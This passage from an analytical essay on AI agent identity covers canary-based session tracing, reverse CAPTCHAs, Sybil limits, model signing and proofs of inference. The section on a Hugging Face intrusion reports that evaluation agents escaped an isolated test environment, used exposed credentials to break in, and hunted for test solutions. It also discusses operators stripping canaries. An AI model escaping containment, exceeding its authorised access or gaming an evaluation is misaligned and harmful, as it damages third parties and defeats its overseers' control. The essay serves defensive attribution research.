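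Requiring more properties to match reduces false matches but makes it easier to miss the right session. If each of five properties occurred by chance in one session in ten, independently of the others, about 0.9% of unrelated sessions would contain at least three of them, and only one in 100,000 would contain all five. But a rule that required all five would miss the right session whenever one property was lost on the way.

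#### Detection rates

The first version of the paper, posted in May 2026, tested the scheme in three settings: synthetic chats and forum threads, real web pages, and an agent solving hacking challenges. In the chat tests, the vendor's search found nearly every exact code when the messages arrived unchanged, with almost no false matches. When the operator's software paraphrased the messages, only about 20% of the codes survived. The canaries based on meaning and style did much better:

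| Setting | Canaries planted | Canaries required | Sessions found, text unchanged | Sessions found, text rewritten | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 20 | 7 | about 100% | over 97% | about 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | about 100% | 82% | none in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking challenges | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | near zero |

The detection rates are impressive, but false matches could be a problem at a large vendor. If 100,000 sessions were active in the search window, a false match rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false matches. Even the result for web pages is compatible with a true rate of about 0.04%, which would produce about 40. Ruling this out requires far more unmarked data, and the revised version of the paper uses about 180,000 unmarked conversations and 200,000 unmarked web pages. It also describes the output as a ranked list of candidates for staff to review, which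 seems right except when the match is a long random code.

Evasion made the operator's agent less effective. In the hacking challenges, software that knew the planted codes and tried to remove them cut the agent's success rate from 51% to 9%, apparently because it also removed information the agent needed. In a separate test with canaries based on meaning, the success rate fell from 42% to 31% when the text was rewritten, but with 45 runs in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

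The first version of the paper claimed that any operator who suppressed the canaries would make its agent unusable. The revised version treats the loss of usefulness as something to measure in each deployment, which fits the evidence better. All the agents and conversations in these tests came from small Qwen models, so it is unclear how much usefulness a stronger agent would lose.

#### The cost of a search

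The vendor searches only the sessions that were active around the time the agent read the canary, so the work grows in proportion to the number of those sessions and doesn't depend on the size of the full archive. Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact codes over 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that searching the numerical tokens in which vendors already store text was about twice as fast as searching the text itself.

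These numbers are low for a large vendor, but the search is easy to divide among many machines. Searching for meaning or style takes more computation, since a classifier has to score every session in the window. The vendor also has to keep the classifier's inputs for a while, and it can't run this search if the request arrives after it has deleted them.

#### What a match proves

A match is good evidence that a particular account's session received the planted content, but that doesn't always mean its agent caused the harm. In a private chat, only one agent should read Rosa's reply. If the authority posts a canary in a public thread, every agent that reads the thread may pass it to a model, including agents that did nothing wrong. The authority also has to reach the agent. It can reply to an agent that is still sending messages, but if an agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to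 guess where it will go next. Chocron and colleagues did not fully test that case.

The account holder may not be the person responsible. An operator can use a stolen API key or open an account under a false name. Someone else may also have hijacked an honest operator's agent by planting instructions in a page it read. The session log still records which model received the content, so a match is some evidence that the agent was running on the claimed model at that moment.

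The scheme doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own hardware, because no vendor has a log to search. It also assumes that vendors answer honestly. Chocron and colleagues argue that even capable attackers accept depending on a vendor to get a better model, and they cite Anthropic's report that a suspected Chinese state group used its coding agent against roughly 30 targets. That fairly describes past cases, but the argument will weaken if operators can download models that are good enough for the job.

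### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its staff had reconstructed the attack in detail from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but they still didn't know which model the attacker had used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards on a hosted model or used an open-weight model that had none.

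Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but the agents escaped and went looking for the test's solutions. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model.

OpenAI didn't learn this from Hugging Face's announcement. According to its technical report, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 19, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, but the activity showed no sign of a connection to Hugging Face.

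The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the same third-party account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies did not establish that they were probably investigating the same incident until they compared their findings, a week after the break-in ended. That day, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running, and it locked away the research model within days. Hugging Face had closed the flaws and replaced the affected credentials by the time of its announcement on July 16.

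Credentials issued in advance would not have identified these agents. Nobody at OpenAI had authorised them to visit Hugging Face, so they had no delegation token or company credential for the purpose. They got in partly by using Hugging Face users' login credentials that were exposed on the internet. Tracing those logins would have led to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

The stolen credentials, however, worked much like canaries, because they were distinctive strings that the agents had picked up at Hugging Face and that reappeared in OpenAI's files. Chocron and colleagues count any long enough piece of an agent's input as a usable canary if it is unique within the search window, even if nobody planted it. Hugging Face could in principle have asked vendors to search for such strings as soon as it had the attacker's log.

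Hugging Face would have had to ask every major vendor to compare its records with Hugging Face's log, without knowing whether any of them was involved. OpenAI would have found a match only if it had searched its internal research sessions as well as its customers' accounts. Because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, Hugging Face would also have been relying on it to report its own agents. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no vendor would have had any record to compare.

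## Proving to be an AI, and limiting agents per operator

A platform that knows which company runs an agent still can't tell from that whether a person typed a particular post, or how many other accounts the company has. Platforms for people similarly want proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a human and that the same human has no other accounts. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle with distorted letters, tests only whether the visitor is human. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of proof-of-personhood systems, points out that one person can solve it many times and open an account each time.

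A platform for agents needs proof of agenthood, which would show that an AI, not a human, runs the account. Because agents have no bodies to count, the platform also needs another way to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one operator poses as thousands.

### Tests that only an AI should pass

A CAPTCHA depends on a task that people find easy and computers find hard, and such tasks still exist. *GestaltBench* (2026) is a set of visual puzzles that require the viewer to combine small cues into a whole image. In one family of puzzles, people recognised 83% of the targets and the best AI model recognised 8%.

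A reverse CAPTCHA needs a task that is hard for people and easy for AI. A modest difference in accuracy isn't enough. In another family of the same puzzles, the best model scored 88% and people 71%, so a single puzzle would let most people through. If the platform required ten correct answers in a row, and the answers were independent, about 3% of people would pass, but the model would pass only 29% of the time.

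Most designs therefore rely on speed. Engel's *Clawptcha* offers tests such as reacting within 100 milliseconds, when people take about 250 on average, or computing a SHA-256 hash in half a second. No person can compute the hash by hand in that time, but a simple script can, without any AI model. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five other reverse CAPTCHAs and found the same weakness in all of them. Passing showed that the visitor was automated but did not distinguish an AI agent from a simple spam bot.

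Adding language makes the task harder for scripts. BOTCHA, a guestbook for agents, gives English instructions for a series of operations on bytes, includes some decoys, and allows 30 seconds. Moltbook's puzzle is a sum written in garbled text. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a study of thirteen agents run on the site for a week, describes the rules. An agent has five minutes to answer, its post stays invisible until it does, and Moltbook suspends the account after ten failures. A person can easily work out the sum by hand in five minutes, so the limit does little to keep people out.

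Browser Use, a company that provides browsers for agents, tried a similar puzzle at sign-up. According to Browser Use, a correct answer earned the agent an API key, and a human could claim the account later through a link valid for an hour. The company had retired the experiment by August 2026. In *Prove You Are a Robot*, Secilmis now advises most users to create a key themselves and give it to their agent. Agents with a cryptocurrency wallet can instead pay through x402, a protocol for making payments within web requests. Neither replacement tests whether the visitor is an AI.

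| Test | Task | Time limit | Results for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clawptcha | React, click at a set moment, factor a number or compute a hash | 0.1 to 5 seconds | — |
| BOTCHA | Carry out byte operations described in English | 30 seconds | Two logged passes, at 11 and 12 seconds |
| Moltbook | Solve a sum written in garbled text | 5 minutes | — |
| aCAPTCHA | Answer questions on three linked passages | 15 seconds each | At most 13 of 20 sessions completed |
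| Proof-of-Agentness | Answer a question about a long report | None | 772 of 800 answers correct |

The last two designs come from researchers at Nankai University in China, who tested them on AI models but not on people.

In aCAPTCHA, the visitor reads three technical passages of about 500 words each, one per round. Later passages refer back to earlier ones without repeating the answers, so the visitor has to remember them. Xu and colleagues tested it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which took a median of 7.1 seconds per passage. They report that 18 of 20 sessions met the 15-second limit, but that figure covers only timing. Some sessions ended early on a wrong answer, leaving 47 recorded rounds instead of 60, so at most 13 sessions can have completed all three rounds. A platform that used the test as it stood would have turned away a genuine agent in at least 7 of the 20 sessions.

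Xu and colleagues estimated human times from published research on reading and typing. An average passage has 682 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At five tokens a second, a person needs 136 seconds to read it. Typing the answer takes about 11 more and deciding takes a fraction of a second, for a total of 148 seconds. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out time for thinking, or too high because it assumes that people read every word, when someone who read the question first might skip much of the passage. Even so, the time limit is about a tenth of the estimate, and an unaided person seems unlikely to meet it three times in a row.

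Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, aim instead to keep out scripts. Their test is one question about a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two scripts that matched words and simple patterns scored 4% and 21%. A score of 21% is too high if the platform allows retries, because a script with five independent attempts would pass at least once about 69% of the time. Xu and Li suggest screening out the questions that simple scripts can solve. A patient human could also pass the test.

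### Relaying the test to an AI

As with Moltbook's puzzle, a person can relay any of these tests to a model and then write the post themselves. Passing shows only that an AI was available to answer. BOTCHA invites visitors to paste its instructions into any AI agent. The guestbook then labels the message "agent verified", whether the agent or its owner chose the words.

Xu and colleagues reply that if a person handles any step, the delay will push the answer past the time limit. If no person is involved, the AI has completed the whole challenge by itself, which makes it an agent by their definition.

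The argument works against someone who copies text by hand. The model typically takes 7 seconds to answer, which leaves that person about 8 seconds to copy the passage across and the answer back, three times over. Software that passes the challenge on adds almost no delay, so the argument fails against it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude a person whose tools meet the time limit. A stricter limit wouldn't help much, because it would exclude honest agents on slow models long before it stopped an automatic relay.

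Their definition also establishes only that an agent completed the challenge. The platform wanted to know who writes the posts, and a person can start writing them as soon as the challenge is over.

Xu and Li claim less, counting a client as passing if a language model takes part in an interaction by interpreting information, choosing an action or producing a response. They accept that an attacker can use a model to pass the challenge and a script for everything afterwards, and they compare this to the services that solve CAPTCHAs for bots. They hope for an economic benefit, since the visitor uses an average of 1,647 tokens on each challenge.

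At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, answering one challenge costs about a sixth of a cent. A spammer might notice that cost if every message required a challenge, but not if one challenge allowed a thousand messages. Moltbook asks for an answer with each post, so spammers can't spread the cost over many posts, but honest agents have to pay it too. Such a test adds a small cost for scripts, but I would not call it proof that the poster is an AI agent.

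### Watching the rest of the visit

A platform can also look at how a visitor behaves throughout the visit, not just during the challenge. Xu and Li had twelve people shop on a test website and compared them with bots and agents doing the same tasks, for a total of 720 visits. They trained four classifiers on 40 features, such as mouse movements, scrolling and timing. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks held back from training.

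All four classifiers correctly identified every human visit, but the test included only 24 of these, by four people. The errors were in telling bots from agents. Two of the classifiers mistook about 13% of bot visits for agent visits, and Xu and Li warn that a script able to imitate an agent's behaviour could get a high score without using a model.

The method also needs a web page that can record what the visitor does. Moltbook's agents post through an API, so there are no mouse movements to record. The platform would have little data besides the timing of requests, which Xu and Li consider unreliable because it is so easy to change. The method also can't detect when a person has told an agent exactly what to post, since the agent still makes the visit.

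### Why accounts are hard to count

Even if a platform could confirm that an AI ran every account, it wouldn't know how many operators were behind them. Unlike a person, who has only one body, an agent consists of files and a connection to a model, and an operator can copy the files in seconds. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, and conclude that enforcing a limit of one running copy requires tying the agent to hardware.

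Most platforms need to know whether 500 votes came from 500 parties or from one. They don't need to decide whether two identical copies count as one agent or two, which is partly a matter of definition.

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft, showed how hard it is to limit the number of identities one party can hold. The paper concerns networks of computers that store copies of one another's files, where a file is safe only if the copies are on machines with different owners. In Douceur's model, participants know one another only through messages, and no central authority vouches for anyone. Their computing power, storage and bandwidth are limited and unequal. Douceur proved that under these conditions one party can always pass for several, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large network is likely to meet.

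One way to check a stranger, considered in the proof, is to set a task that uses up resources. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, say a laptop that can solve one puzzle a minute. A party whose machines can solve 1,000 puzzles a minute can then pass as 1,000 identities. That limit holds only if everyone is tested at once. If the tests take place at different times, the same machines can be reused to pass as any number of identities.

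Participants could instead rely on introductions, accepting a newcomer if, say, three existing members vouch for it. But a party that has obtained three identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even a party with only one laptop can obtain many identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 900 such members, it can present a different name to each group of three and gain 300 identities.

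The result doesn't apply to a central authority that can use information from outside the network, such as a passport. Moltbook is a central party, but it isn't an authority in this sense, since it learns about operators mostly from what they send. Reverse CAPTCHAs don't help Moltbook count operators, because they test resources, and an operator can rent enough capacity from a model vendor to answer for every account, even if the platform tests them all at once.

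### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

Operators open accounts in large numbers when there is enough to gain. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the developers had gone through services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

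These were customer accounts at Anthropic, a model vendor, which also produced the figures. The figures are still good evidence of scale, because a vendor can see much more than an ordinary platform can. Anthropic had payment details, network addresses, the full text of requests and information from other companies. It linked the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The Moonshot accounts were harder to recognise as one operation because they were of several types.

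In response, Anthropic improved its detection of coordinated accounts, shared technical indicators with other companies, and tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most.

### Verified humans

A platform that can't count operators directly can require each account to be tied to something hard to obtain in quantity, most obviously a person.

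Moltbook's rule of one agent per human relies on X accounts, but one person can open several. Wilson and colleagues mention online reports that agents had created other agents that passed the site's verification. An owner's account also reveals little about who is writing. Li found no significant association between the characteristics of owners' X accounts and whether their agents posted on a regular schedule.

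World, an identity network co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, offers a stricter check. It scans a person's irises to confirm they haven't registered before, then issues a credential called a World ID. Its AgentKit lets the holder attach proof of that credential to an agent. A platform can then recognise that a unique human backs the agent, and can treat all of that person's agents as a group without learning the person's name. For example, it might allow each person one free trial, however many agents they run.

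AgentKit limits the number of people an operator can appear to be. It doesn't show that the credential's holder wrote the agent's instructions, supervises the agent or knows what it does. Holders can lend or sell their credentials, and TechCrunch reported in 2023 on a black market in China for World IDs obtained by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. With a limit of one account per person, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts still has to find 10,000 people willing to take part. That is much harder than opening 10,000 email accounts, though the cost depends on what the poorest willing sellers will accept.

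### Fees and deposits

Charging a fee for each account is easier than scanning irises, and it limits an operator to the number of accounts it can afford. A deposit costs honest operators less than a fee, because the platform returns it unless the account breaks the rules, and it costs dishonest operators more.

Suppose a platform charges either a $5 fee per account or a $100 deposit, and operators can borrow at 5% a year.

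| | 10 accounts | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $50 | $50,000 |
| Money tied up in deposits | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Interest on the deposits for one year | $50 | $50,000 |
| Further loss if the platform confiscates one deposit in five | $200 | $200,000 |

For an honest operator, a year's interest on the deposit costs the same as the fee. A spammer who loses one deposit in five pays five times as much, $250,000 instead of $50,000 for 10,000 accounts. The deposit costs spammers more than the fee only if the platform catches them. Operators also have to trust the platform not to confiscate deposits unfairly, and a hobbyist may find it hard to spare $1,000 even for a year.

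The price per account is the same in both columns. An operator who expects to make $8 from each account will pay the $5 fee for 10,000 accounts as readily as for one. Charging more for each additional account would discourage large operators, but only if the platform knew which accounts had the same operator. Otherwise an operator could register each account under a different name and pay the lowest price every time.

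Fees work better if the platform also bans bad accounts quickly. If each of the 10,000 accounts lasted a week before the operator had to replace it, the fees would come to $50,000 a week, or $2.6 million a year. Deposits have the same effect only if they stay locked long enough. If an operator can withdraw $100 after a day and use it for another account, one deposit can support hundreds of accounts over a year, just as Douceur's machines can pass one test after another.

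A $5 fee on each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's figures would have come to $120,000, or three quarters of a cent for each of the 16 million exchanges. That would hardly have deterred a company developing its own AI models, but the same fee would probably have stopped Nagli from registering accounts on Moltbook in bulk to make a point.

Operators can also pool money more easily than anything else on the list. A reseller can pay the deposits for its customers' accounts and charge the customers by the day, and the platform sees only that someone has paid.

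### Reputation and processors

A platform can give new accounts few privileges and let them earn more through good behaviour over time. If some privileges require a year of good behaviour, for example, an operator who opens 10,000 accounts today must wait a year before any of them can have those privileges.

However, waiting is easy for software. An operator can leave thousands of agents posting harmless comments for a year, paying only for some model calls, and have them recommend one another, which is the same problem Douceur found with introductions. An operator who doesn't want to wait can buy established accounts, since a reputation belongs to whoever holds the key. Strict rules for newcomers also burden honest newcomers, who have no history either.

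Reputation gives an operator something to lose. An agent that has built up a good record over two years is worth more to its owner than a new one, so the owner is less likely to use it for spam. A platform can use this without knowing how many accounts the owner has, provided that influence is limited to accounts that took time to build.

The remaining option is to tie each account to a specific processor. Some processors contain a secret key, installed by the manufacturer, that the owner can't easily extract. If the platform accepts one account per processor, an operator with 10,000 accounts needs access to 10,000 processors. Copying the agent's files doesn't give the operator another account, which is why Otsuka and colleagues single out hardware as the way to enforce uniqueness.

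One processor can run many agents, so the rule would also penalise a company that runs fifty honest agents on one server. The platform has to record which processors it has counted, or an operator could register many accounts from the same machine. Cloud companies rent out machines by the hour, so an operator may need each processor only during registration, unless the platform repeats the check later. Most agents call a model on a vendor's computers, so the processor counted is usually the one running the operator's software, not the model.

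The platform also has to trust that the manufacturer put a different key in each processor and kept no copies. The manufacturer then acts as the central authority that Douceur found necessary.

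## Signed model files and proofs of computation

Identifying an agent's operator or limiting the operator's accounts doesn't show which model the agent runs on. Some model developers sign the files they release, which takes little computation but authenticates only the file. Cryptographers can also prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular output, though this takes much more computation.

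### How a developer signs a model

A released model is a folder of files. Besides the weights, which usually fill several files, it contains settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign the whole folder. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry group. The signing program hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, which in simplified form looks like this:

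```
config.json                  5b1e...
tokenizer.json               c07a...
weights-1-of-2.safetensors   91d4...
weights-2-of-2.safetensors   3fe8...
```

The developer signs the manifest and publishes the signature as a separate file. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature. These checks are useful because, as Google (2025) points out, nobody can tell by inspecting a model's weights whether an attacker has tampered with them.

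The developer can sign with an ordinary private key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the developer logs in to a company account and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to that account. The certificate expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived key for a thief to steal. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, built so that outsiders can detect any change to an old entry. If a thief took over the account and signed a doctored model, a developer who monitors the log could find the entry. Developers who use their own keys or a private copy of Sigstore may leave no public record.

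IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and tells users which IBM email address the certificate should name, though it calls the feature experimental. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company uses the OpenSSF format to sign every model that customers can download from its NGC catalog.

A signature on a model file does not show how the developer made the model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for signed records of how software was built, including the source files and the build system. A similar record for a model could help someone investigate where its weights came from. Like the signature, though, it would describe the file and not the agent that claims to use it.

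### What a signed file leaves open

The signature on a model file shows who published the file and that nobody has altered it since. This mainly helps whoever deploys the model, who is often not its developer, as OpenSSF notes. The platform never receives the file. An operator can download a signed model, verify it, and then have its agent call a cheaper one, and the signature on the unused file remains valid. Evidence that a machine loaded the file can come from the machine's processor, but not from the developer's signature.

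Hashes also don't show how similar two different models are. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, adjusts the weights. Compression, or quantization, rounds them so that the model needs less memory, so a weight of 0.7312 might become 0.75. Either change produces an unrelated hash, even if the model behaves almost as before. If one operator compresses a model to fit a smaller graphics card and another retrains it to remove its safeguards, neither hash will match one the developer published, and the hashes won't show which change was harmless.

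*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record that links a compressed model to its original. The record contains the hashes of both models and the size of the rounding errors in each layer, since unusually large errors might be a sign of tampering. Small errors don't show that the compressed model is safe. Sharif cites research in which attackers who could alter a model's weights made it look harmless at full precision but behave maliciously once compressed, with a success rate of 88.7%.

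Outsiders cannot hash the strongest models because they do not have the files. If a vendor announces the hash of its newest model, nobody outside the company can confirm it. The announcement does stop the vendor from later presenting a different file to an auditor as the same model, but the vendor could show the auditor the right file and still serve customers with another.

### Model hashes in identity records

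Several designs for agent identity include a model hash anyway. The most detailed treatment comes from Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, who build an agent's identity from four layers:

- an algorithmic fingerprint, which includes the model hash, the architecture and the version
- a behavioural fingerprint, such as response time and refusal rate
- a decentralized identifier with its keys
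- a record of the agent's owner and what the owner has authorised

Ramil and colleagues present the model hash as a way to tie identity directly to code, and they prove that an attacker without an agent's private key has only a negligible chance of passing as that agent. The proof is sound under its assumptions, but it doesn't use the model hash. As they acknowledge, it requires only that signatures are hard to forge and that each identifier leads to one agent. An agent could have a valid identifier and key with no model information. All agents on the same release also have the same hash, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

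The proof therefore supports the continuity claim. For the model claim, Ramil and colleagues rely on the agent's behaviour, because agents don't disclose their weights after deployment, which prevents anyone from recomputing the hash. They prove that a check will detect a swapped model if the swap moves some monitored measure, such as response time, past a set threshold. This is close to true by definition, and they acknowledge that a swap will go undetected if it keeps every measure within its threshold.

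In their example, an agent's record lists a response time of under 200 milliseconds, but the agent takes 220. They treat this as a warning, which could mean that the model has changed or that the server is busy. The agent also signs its own performance records, which helps a dishonest operator. As in the agent registries, the hash is only a declaration by the operator or by an issuer who has vouched for it. Otsuka and colleagues make the same criticism of model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and intended use. A card doesn't guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

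### Labels on content and signed responses

Signing the output would bring the evidence closer to what the platform receives. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, does this for images, video and other media. A generator that supports it attaches a signed manifest that names the tool and contains a hash of the content. Editing tools can add entries later. OpenAI has attached C2PA manifests to generated images since 2024.

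A valid manifest on an image is good evidence of which company's tool produced the image, but weak evidence about the agent that posted it, because the agent may run on one company's model and call another's image generator, or its operator may have found the image online. A missing manifest proves very little, since screenshots don't preserve manifests and many sites remove attached data from uploads. Most posts by agents are plain text, which the operator's software copies into a request without any label that came with it. Watermarks avoid this problem by putting the signal in the words, but a platform has to detect them statistically.

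A vendor could instead sign each response. In Sharif's draft, the signed statement contains a hash of the output, a hash of the prompt, the model's name, a hash of its weights, the time and a nonce. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed outputs in a way that tied them to a specific model version and its training data. This doesn't rule out vendors that sign responses without mentioning the training data, but Sharif gives no example.

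*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts because the vendor signs them, and the customer wants to detect cheating by the vendor. This is a strong objection if the customer suspects the vendor of serving a cheaper model. But a platform usually suspects the operator more than the vendor, and a large vendor has little reason to lie on behalf of a spammer. Vendor signatures would therefore be much more useful to a platform than to Song's customer.

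Signed responses would still leave gaps. The signature covers the complete response, so it fails if the operator posts only one paragraph or corrects a comma. The platform also receives only a hash of the prompt, so unless the operator reveals the prompt, it can't tell whether the model composed the post or repeated a sentence a person had typed. Sharif acknowledges that anyone with an account can obtain signed outputs for inputs of their choosing, and suggests rate-limiting requests and including the prompt's hash. Those measures make abuse easier to trace, but they don't show who decided what the post would say.

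### How a proof of inference works

An honest operator can also be wrong about its model. Many operators buy access through routing services, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a router that secretly substitutes another model to save money. A proof of inference (the process of running a trained model) can rule this out without requiring anyone to trust the router or vendor. It works as follows:

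1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model's weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives a simple form of commitment, which is a hash of the data combined with a random number. The vendor can't later switch to other weights, and the random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about them.
2. The vendor runs the model on a prompt and keeps the intermediate results.
3. From these, it computes a proof that the committed weights turn that prompt into that output.
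4. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the output and the proof can check it, without a copy of the weights.

Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and there is an old shortcut for checking it. Suppose someone claims that A times B equals C:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |
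```

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and treats them as a column. Multiplying B by this column gives 23 and 31, and multiplying A by that result gives 85 and 193. Multiplying C by the original column also gives 85 and 193, so the claim passes. If C had contained 23 instead of 22, the first number would have been 88 and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual multiplication method takes a billion steps, while this check takes about three million.

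Proof systems extend this idea with cryptography that lets the checker verify such equations without seeing the matrices. The random numbers must be unpredictable, or the prover could invent a wrong answer that happens to pass. Most systems derive them by hashing what the prover has already committed to, so the prover can't choose them and anyone can check the proof later without contacting the vendor. A zero-knowledge proof also masks the values it reveals, so the checker learns nothing about the weights beyond what the output shows. To keep the work manageable, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) proves small pieces of a model's computation separately and merges them into one proof.

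Rounding causes a more practical problem. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may change the order from one request to the next, and a tiny difference can change a word of the output and everything after it. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and prove what that version does.

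### The largest models proved so far

Proof systems have quickly become able to handle larger models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a system that took close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving is still slow on ordinary processors, even for very small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens through GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019.

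In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, which they tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) mentions just one previous proof for Maverick, which needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens take about 9 seconds of a graphics processor's time. The vendor must first commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, but *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

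Two other systems handle models of about 30 billion parameters. One is Sable, which Solberg has released as open-source code and describes in *Sable* (2026). The other comes from the start-up Attestable, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reviewed the company's figures in August.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
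| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | about 110 | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 | 5 to 8 MB | under 1 second | Advertised, but outsiders couldn't check |

These speeds are not directly comparable because the systems use different hardware and text lengths. FlashProve's figure is for batches of 24 short texts, which use the processor efficiently. As of August 12, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders rerun its tests.

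Producing a proof still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much processor time as normal serving, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own whole-number version of the model, which costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public rental prices. The token count includes the prompt, so a 50-word comment on a long thread could cost as much to prove as a short essay.

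If each of the roughly 185,000 active agents counted on Moltbook made one such comment a day, proving them all with Sable would cost about $12,000 a day. The platform would have to receive about 26 terabytes of proofs a day and run about 40 processor cores continuously to check them. A shop could more easily afford 6 cents to check an agent about to spend €300, but a forum might prefer to check only a few posts.

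### What the proofs cover

Systems that look similar in the table prove different statements. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, the most likely next one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard that doesn't require each token to be the model's first choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their answers, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete.

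Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices, which must follow from a number fixed in advance. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, though most agents use models with secret weights.

The whole-number version is also a slightly different model. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These differences may have little effect on quality. In Solberg's tests of two Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But a vendor that serves the original can't always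 produce a proof for the exact text it sent, so it would have to serve the whole-number version or use a test that allows for some difference.

FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that their protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. Pogorelec reports that they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the software people run all match. But on every test proof, the fast checking program agreed with a slower one verified in Lean.

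Even a perfect proof would cover only the step from prompt to output. To check it, a platform needs the prompt, which for an agent includes its instructions, the thread it read and perhaps private notes. If the operator shares all this, the platform can see whether the model was answering the thread or copying a sentence from its owner. The platform must still trust the operator to use the same model for the next post, unless that post has its own proof. The operator also can't produce a proof for a secret model without the vendor's help, and Anthropic presented FlashProve as intermediate progress, not as a service.

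### Checking part of the work

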